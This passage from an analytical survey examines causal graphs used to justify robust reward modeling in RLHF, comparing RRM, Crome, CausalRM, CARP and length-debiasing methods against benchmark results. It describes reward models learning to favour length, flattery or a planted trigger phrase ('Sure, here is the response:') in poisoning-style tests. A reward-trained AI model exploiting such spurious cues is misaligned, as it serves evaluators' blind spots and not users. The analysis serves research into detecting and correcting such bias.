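Fresh labels can fail to correct a mistake that annotators would fix if they could. In the length example, the share of random pairs with one long and one short response falls from half to 18%, and it would fall to 2% if 99% of responses were long. Annotators who would prefer shorter answers then rarely get to choose one. The HH-RLHF paper raised the concern that RLHF would make responses less varied, and partly addressed it by collecting data from several versions of the model at once. A developer could also instruct the model to answer briefly in a random fifth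 of cases.

The experiments only partly support the optimistic view. In the HH-RLHF comparison, crowdworkers from the same pool supplied the labels and judged the resulting models. In the study by Wolf and colleagues, one simulated annotator did both. Both studies show that later labels can produce models the labellers like more, but neither could have detected a taste that the labellers shared and that users would be better off without.

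Detecting that requires a measure that doesn't come from the same labels. On user prompts, the reward model scored version 12 of Meta's model above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but a test on real users found almost no change in how many engaged and a 2.9% fall in how much they engaged. The test exposed the problem with version 12, although engagement is a doubtful standard for a chatbot because people can spend more time with one that flatters them. For factual questions, a developer could have experts check the accuracy of a random sample of winning responses in every round. If the win rate of longer responses held steady while their advantage in accuracy disappeared, the model would be learning a preference for length from the labels.

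## What the published graphs allow a reward model to ignore

Several research teams have drawn causal graphs to justify training a reward model to ignore length, formatting or stock phrases, or to give them less weight. This training overrules the annotators if the graph has an arrow from the feature to the label, because the arrow means that annotators themselves respond to the feature. If the arrow instead ends at the reward model's score, the model may be using a feature that annotators don't care about, in which case the training corrects a mistake.

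### Arrows into the label and arrows into the score

These graphs need an arrow A → r, for the effect of style on the reward model's score, in addition to A → L. If a reward model detects length but not completeness, its score can depend on length even when there is no arrow A → L.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, adapt a graph like the one Tien and colleagues drew for robots. In this graph, the prompt and response, their length, and annotator noise all affect the reward. Shen and colleagues write that annotators tend to favour longer sentences, but also that reward models wrongly assume people prefer longer responses. If annotators do favour length, that assumption is correct. They also call length a confounder, but it is a feature of the finished text, so it can't be a common cause of the text and the label. Length is a mediator if annotators respond to it,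 and otherwise it only correlates with content.

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by drawing the true reward and the human label as separate variables, with a direct arrow from style to the label. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) instead use one variable for the human-labelled or true reward, which they assume depends only on the prompt and the content. Their graph cannot represent an annotator who likes lists, so the unwanted arrow is A → r.

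Two newer graphs have no human label. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) draws relevant and irrelevant factors that both affect the predicted reward. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* draws an intention in the prompt and an independent artifact, which together produce the response that the reward model scores. The table compares these graphs with RRM, the robust reward model of Liu and colleagues.

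| Method | Unwanted arrow | What the reward model may ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Product of experts (Shen) | A → L or A → r, depending on the passage | Whatever a small model learns quickly |
| RRM (Liu) | A → L | Anything about the responses that doesn't depend on the prompt |
| Independence penalty (Wang) | A → L | An attribute that the developer names |
| Crome (Srivastava) | A → r | Whatever a language model doesn't list as relevant to the prompt |
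| CausalRM (Yang) | A → r | Information that doesn't help to predict labels |
| CARP (the prompt-intention graph) | A → r, which it weakens by strengthening the effect of intention | Whatever doesn't help to reconstruct the prompt |

None of these graphs includes the generating model, the display order, the selection rule or the round of collection. Of these, only Shen and colleagues' mentions annotators, and only as a source of bias and noise. By contrast, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar let annotators' traits affect both prompts and labels. Srivastava and colleagues explicitly assume that a different labeller would not change the relationship between content and reward. This assumption excludes cases like the medical example, in which doctors and other people wanted different answers.

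The omissions matter for the data these teams used. Liu and colleagues randomly swap the two responses in the reward model's input, which stops the model from learning to favor a position but doesn't undo any effect the original order had on annotators. Their dataset's creators had also deleted many pairs with similar scores. GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback, which is the largest source of that dataset and the dataset Srivastava and colleagues used, so much of the evidence for these graphs of human preference is about an AI judge.

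The evidence for the independence penalty doesn't match its graph. The conditional variant removed far more of the planted phrase than the unconditional variant, but the graph doesn't imply the conditional variant.

### Two graphs that fit the same labels

In the RRM graph, Q measures how much better Y1 serves the prompt than Y2, and A measures the difference in artifacts such as length. Q depends on the prompt and both responses, while A depends only on the responses. Q affects the label, and A may also affect it.

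Liu and colleagues prove that ordinary labels can't always answer it. Suppose that annotators respond only to quality:

P(Y1 wins) = σ(bQ + α).

Suppose also that artifacts and quality correlate perfectly, so that A = cQ + d for some positive c. Then cQ = A − d, and

bQ + α = (b − c)Q + A + (α − d).

The right-hand side gives artifacts a weight of 1, yet both sides predict the same choices for every pair in the data.

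For example, let b = 3 and c = 2, with α and d both zero. One formula gives log-odds of 3Q and the other gives Q + A, so they differ only for pairs in which A isn't 2Q. If Y1 is one unit better and both responses are equally long, the first formula gives Y1 a 95% chance of winning and the second gives it 73%. The data contain no pairs on which the formulas differ, which is a complete failure of overlap, so more labels of the same kind wouldn't show which formula is right.

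The problem extends beyond the case covered by the proof, because nobody observes Q. Liu and colleagues allow it to be any signal that depends on the prompt and the two responses. Suppose annotators choose the longer response 80% of the time and consider nothing else. An analyst could define Q as the log-odds that they choose Y1. This Q is a function of the two responses, so it meets the formal definition, and the label depends only on Q. The graph without A → L would then fit perfectly, although the annotators looked only at length. Ruling this out requires a separate measure of quality, such as fact-checking.

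Liu and colleagues derive two conditions that should hold if artifacts don't affect the label:

- A ⊥ L | Y1, Y2
- A ⊥ L | Q

The condition on Y1 and Y2 can't distinguish the graphs if A is a fixed function of the text. Fixing both responses also fixes their word counts, headings and opening phrases. A has only one possible value, so it is independent of the label even if annotators care only about length. In their proof, Liu and colleagues add random noise to A and let it depend on the prompt, which would make the condition informative but contradicts their definition of an artifact.

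The condition on Q is more useful. It requires that the difference in length doesn't predict the winner among pairs with the same difference in quality. But this condition also can't be tested without a measure of quality.

### Training on answers to other questions

RRM's remedy is to add pairs that no annotator has judged. Liu and colleagues shuffle the dataset twice, which gives each prompt its own two responses and four borrowed from other prompts. These six responses make 15 pairs, the original and 14 new ones:

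- Eight pairs match one of the prompt's own responses against a borrowed one. The prompt's own response wins, even if annotators originally rejected it.
- Six pairs contain two borrowed responses, and the recorded label is a tie.

If the question is about cake pans, a plain answer about cake pans beats a well-formatted answer about visas. The visa answer ties with a plain answer about tax, which is also off topic.

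This weakens the link between style and winning because each response is preferred when paired with its own prompt and rejected when paired with a different one. Liu and colleagues report that the chosen response was longer in around 60% of the original pairs. If the developer kept all 14 new pairs for each original pair and counted ties as half a win, the figure would fall to (60 + 14 × 50)/15 = 50.7%.

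Liu and colleagues took a random half of the new pairs and kept those for which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This brought the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. In the resulting set, chosen responses were shorter on average than rejected ones. An ordinary reward model that favours length will make more mistakes when the right response is short, so the filter may have overcorrected for length.

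Liu and colleagues then argue that training on this data leaves no arrow from A to L, because such an arrow would violate the two conditions, which the new pairs satisfy. But a rule produced the new labels, rather than annotators. If annotators choose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time, they will still do so however many artificial pairs a developer adds, so the added pairs can only change A → r.

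They don't guarantee even that. Let t be 1 if a response is on topic and 0 if it isn't, let ℓ be its length in hundreds of words, and suppose that

r = t × (10 + ℓ).

An on-topic response scores more than 10 and a borrowed one scores 0, so two borrowed responses tie. This reward model predicts almost every added label correctly, yet when both responses are on topic, it scores the longer one higher. The added pairs can't rule this out because they never include two relevant answers that make the same points at different lengths. It may be easier for a real reward model to learn to ignore length altogether, but that has to be tested.

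Liu and colleagues tested RRM by planting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in about a tenth of the chosen responses. They then added the phrase to some candidate answers at random and had reward models pick the best of 8 or 64 candidates. RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than an ordinary reward model did. This is good evidence because the phrase adds nothing to an answer.

The results are less consistent on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. Two other teams retrained RRM to compare it with their own methods. Srivastava and colleagues used only UltraFeedback, and the CARP paper used a random tenth of the dataset that Liu and colleagues had started from. The table shows accuracy for an ordinary reward model, then for RRM.

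| Tested in | Safety | Reasoning | Average of four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| The RRM paper | 78.5% → 83.9% | 94.6% → 90.6% | 80.6% → 84.2% |
| The Crome paper | 77.5% → 74.7% | 85.9% → 87.3% | 81.2% → 82.5% |
| The CARP paper | 89.7% → 81.0% | 82.9% → 91.4% | 83.1% → 84.4% |

RRM improved the average in the original experiment and in both retests. But safety rose and reasoning fell in the original, while safety fell and reasoning rose in the retests. The CARP version also had to handle ties differently, so the retests aren't exact replications.

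One possible reason for the loss of safety is that a refusal such as "I can't help with that" suits many dangerous requests. If annotators rejected a response that explained how to make a weapon, RRM's rule still labels that explanation as better than a refusal taken from a different prompt. Liu and colleagues assume that rejected responses are still acceptable, since a language model usually wrote them for the prompt they answer, but this is a poor assumption for dangerous requests.

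RRM's effect on response length is also unreliable. In the original paper, a language model trained with RRM wrote 1,723 characters on average, compared with 2,416 for one trained with an ordinary reward model. Using RRM raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 33.5% to 52.5%, but raised the raw win rate only from 41.1% to 43.3%. In the retest by Srivastava and colleagues, the language model trained with RRM wrote slightly longer responses than the one trained with the ordinary reward model.

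### Rewriting content or length

Crome edits responses as well as reusing existing ones. For each prompt, a language model lists the qualities that matter, then improves one of them in a response that annotators rejected or worsens one in a response they chose. Crome labels the better version as preferred. For example, for a prompt about two causes of global warming, one rewrite made the rejected answer more accurate and another made it more concise.

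A second kind of pair places two responses under an unrelated question and records a tie. Suppose the more accurate rewrite is also longer. Under the original question, its win could teach the reward model to value either accuracy or length. Under an unrelated question, accuracy no longer matters but the difference in length remains, so the tie should teach the model to ignore length. However, the reward t × (10 + ℓ) would also pass this test.

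The theoretical analysis in the 2025 version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* concludes that a regression on the first kind of pair can recover the weights on content, with an error that depends only weakly on the number of style attributes. The analysis assumes that style doesn't depend on content, so improving the content by one unit changes the log-odds by β_Q, the weight on content. But if each improvement also adds one unit of length, the change is β_Q + β_A, where β_A is the weight on length, and such pairs determine only this sum no matter how many the developer creates.

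The same paper later acknowledges that changing content can change style, and that length may change with clarity. For example, the more accurate answer about global warming needs extra words to explain how greenhouse gases trap heat and how darker surfaces absorb radiation.

Crome also uses a language model to decide what counts as content. The model's list for the global warming question included conciseness, although the paper gives length as an example of a spurious attribute. A list for each prompt is more sensible than one rule for all prompts, but these lists contain the attributes that should matter according to a language model. Nobody checked whether they matched what annotators had responded to.

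The results are still encouraging. Srivastava and colleagues selected 1,105 RewardBench pairs in which the better response was at least 20 tokens shorter. Crome chose the better response in 83.1% of these pairs, compared with 68.6% for RRM and 65.3% for an ordinary reward model. A model that penalised length would also do well on this test, but Crome had the highest accuracy on RewardBench overall (87.8%), so it is unlikely to penalise length strongly. A language model trained with Crome still wrote almost as much as one trained with the ordinary reward model (3,445 characters against 3,572).

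The 2025 version also tried on-topic ties. The language model rewrote the rejected response to match the chosen one's content while keeping its original style, and the label became a tie. Unlike off-topic ties, these pairs penalise a reward model whose preference for longer answers appears only when both answers are relevant. On-topic ties gave the best results on reWordBench, which tests whether paraphrases, odd punctuation and similar changes alter a reward model's ranking. Off-topic ties did best on RewardBench.

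Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, separate length from content more directly. In their graph, content and length produce the response, which then determines the reward model's score. They start with pairs in which the preferred response is the longer one, and use GPT-4o-mini to make two kinds of variant:

- Variants with the same content and a different length. If more than half of them reverse the preference, the method classifies the pair as length-biased. It then trains the reward model to prefer the original loser to a version of the winner cut to the same length.
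- Variants with the same length and worse content. The reward model learns to prefer the original to these.

Kim and colleagues removed the human labels and scored the responses with a reference reward model, and the method then classified 47.4% of 49,861 pairs as length-biased. That percentage therefore doesn't estimate how often people choose by length. No person compared the shortened winner with the loser either, so the new label can contradict an annotator's choice based on scores from a model that the researchers suspect of length bias.

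The method also assumes that any preference between two responses of about equal length reflects content, but it could equally reflect tone or bold type. Cutting a worked explanation to half its length may keep its meaning but make it harder to follow, in which case the reversal would show that the extra length had been useful.

Kim and colleagues tested their reward models on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter response. Their method raised accuracy from 24.9% to 49.3%. Chance is 50%, and the new model's average on the original RewardBench was also close to that, at 50.6%. So the method removed most of the preference for length, but these results don't show that the reward model had learned to judge content. Its scores can't have been random, though, because a language model trained with them wrote responses about 45% shorter than one trained with the original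 reward model and had a higher raw win rate against a reference model (32.6% versus 28.5%, according to an AI judge).

### Separating style without naming it

Crome and the method of Kim and colleagues need a language model to write new responses. Three other methods are designed to separate style from content during training.

Shen and colleagues train a large and a small reward model together so that their combined score fits the labels. The small model receives a version of the text with random noise added. It is supposed to learn length, leaving the large model to learn what people want. After training, the developer discards the small model.

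This allows the large model to ignore whatever is easy to learn, but easy features aren't always unwanted. A small model can probably recognise a refusal, for example, and refusing is often right. The small model also seems to learn much more than length. In a comparison at four model sizes, the "bias-only" expert's accuracy at predicting human choices was always within one percentage point of the main expert's. At the largest size, they scored 66.7% and 67.5% respectively. Either length explains nearly everything the main expert learned, or the "bias-only" expert learned a lot besides length.

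The method reduced the rank correlation between length and score from 0.39 to 0.24 for one base model, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for another. When human evaluators compared responses from the resulting language model with those from ordinary RLHF, the resulting model had a win rate of 57.5%, counting each tie as half a win. Few of the other methods have been tested with human evaluators.

CausalRM splits the reward model's internal representation of a response into two parts, only one of which affects the score. Training makes the part that affects the score predict the labels and makes the other part useless for predicting them. The two parts together must retain enough information to reconstruct the original representation.

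If annotators favour longer responses, length helps to predict their choices, so training moves it from the ignored part to the part that determines the score. The method can justifiably discard only information that doesn't predict labels, and information that annotators shouldn't have used may still predict them. A further penalty limits how much information the scoring part can hold, but it doesn't specifically target style.

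Even so, CausalRM did well in a test with a planted phrase. Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses in training, and to a random 30% of responses in testing. Exactly one response has the phrase in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of test pairs. Without planted phrases, the ordinary reward model's accuracy was 70.6%. If it always chose the response with the phrase in those pairs and performed as usual in the rest, it would score 0.58 × 70.6 + 0.42 × 50 = 62%. It scored 59.2%, so it had apparently learned to choose the response with the phrase almost every time. CausalRM scored 70.6% with the planted phrases, only 1.7 points below its accuracy without them.

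The training objective doesn't readily explain this success, because the phrase predicted the training labels well. The limit on information may explain part of it, since InfoRM, an earlier method with such a limit but without the split representation, scored 66.8%.

Yang and colleagues also report that CausalRM's average score hardly changed with the length of preferred maths solutions. This is weaker evidence because scores for different problems aren't comparable.

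CARP measures how well a response reflects the intention behind the prompt. A decoder tries to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response, and the error s is low if it succeeds. The training loss becomes

Loss = −Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + k × (s(chosen) − s(rejected))),

where k sets the strength of the adjustment. If ordinary training would give a response the score r₀, the new score is r₀ − k × s. Suppose annotators are evenly split between two responses and k × s is one point lower for the first. The new reward model will score the first response one point higher, as if it would win 73% of the time. The extra point comes from the developer, not from the annotators.

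In a test with 300 pairs, the decoder's error was lower for the chosen response than for a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases, but lower than for the rejected response in only 48.7%. The CARP paper interprets this as a sign that the measure complements human preferences. It also means that the measure had no detectable relationship with what people preferred in this sample, so the labels don't support the paper's graph.

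The adjustment still raised the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, weighted by the number of pairs in each part, from 83.2% to 86.8%. When two answers were meant to differ only in length, an ordinary reward model scored the shorter one higher 24.6% of the time and the adjusted model did so 48.0% of the time, close to an even split. This comparison used only helpfulness prompts, but it directly tests the arrow A → r. The method has trouble with refusals, because a good refusal may contain little about the request. Accuracy on safety fell from 89.7% to 88.2%, even though the researchers had switched off the adjustment for about the most extreme 7% of training pairs.

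### From path to licence

The path that connects style with the label determines what a reward model may ignore. In the table, "ignore" means changing the style alone should not change the score, and "keep" means it may. "Adjust for" means the analyst should account for a variable when estimating the reward, without rewarding that variable. "Undecidable" means more labels of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter.

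| Path | Licence | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Better models use the style: A ← M → Q → L | Ignore the style and adjust for the model | A record of which model wrote each response, and both styles from each model |
| The style accompanies content: A ← Y → Q → L | Ignore the style and keep the content | Pairs in which style and content point in different directions |
| Style and content always move together | Undecidable | People's judgments of responses that separate the two |
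| The style makes a response easier to use: A → U → L | Keep | Evidence that users benefit as annotators did |
| Annotators use the style as a shortcut: A → L | Ignore | Evidence that annotators change their votes once they check the content |
| Annotators respond to the style for an unknown reason: A → L | Undecidable | A standard of quality from outside the labels |
| The prompt changes what the style is worth | Keep, with a value that varies by prompt | Enough variation in style for each kind of prompt |
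| Annotators' traits affect prompts and choices: X ← H → L | Adjust for the annotator; undecidable without overlap | Different annotators judging the same prompts |
| Display order affects the choice: O → L | Adjust for order, then leave it out of the score | Random order, or a record of it |
| A filter depends on style together with content or the label | Adjust by reweighting; undecidable if the filter is unknown | A log or random sample of the pairs it removed |
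| Responses and annotators change between rounds | Adjust for the round | Some of the same pairs judged in every round |
| The developer set the label first: L → Y → A | Ignore style differences that the instructions introduced | A record of how each pair got its label |
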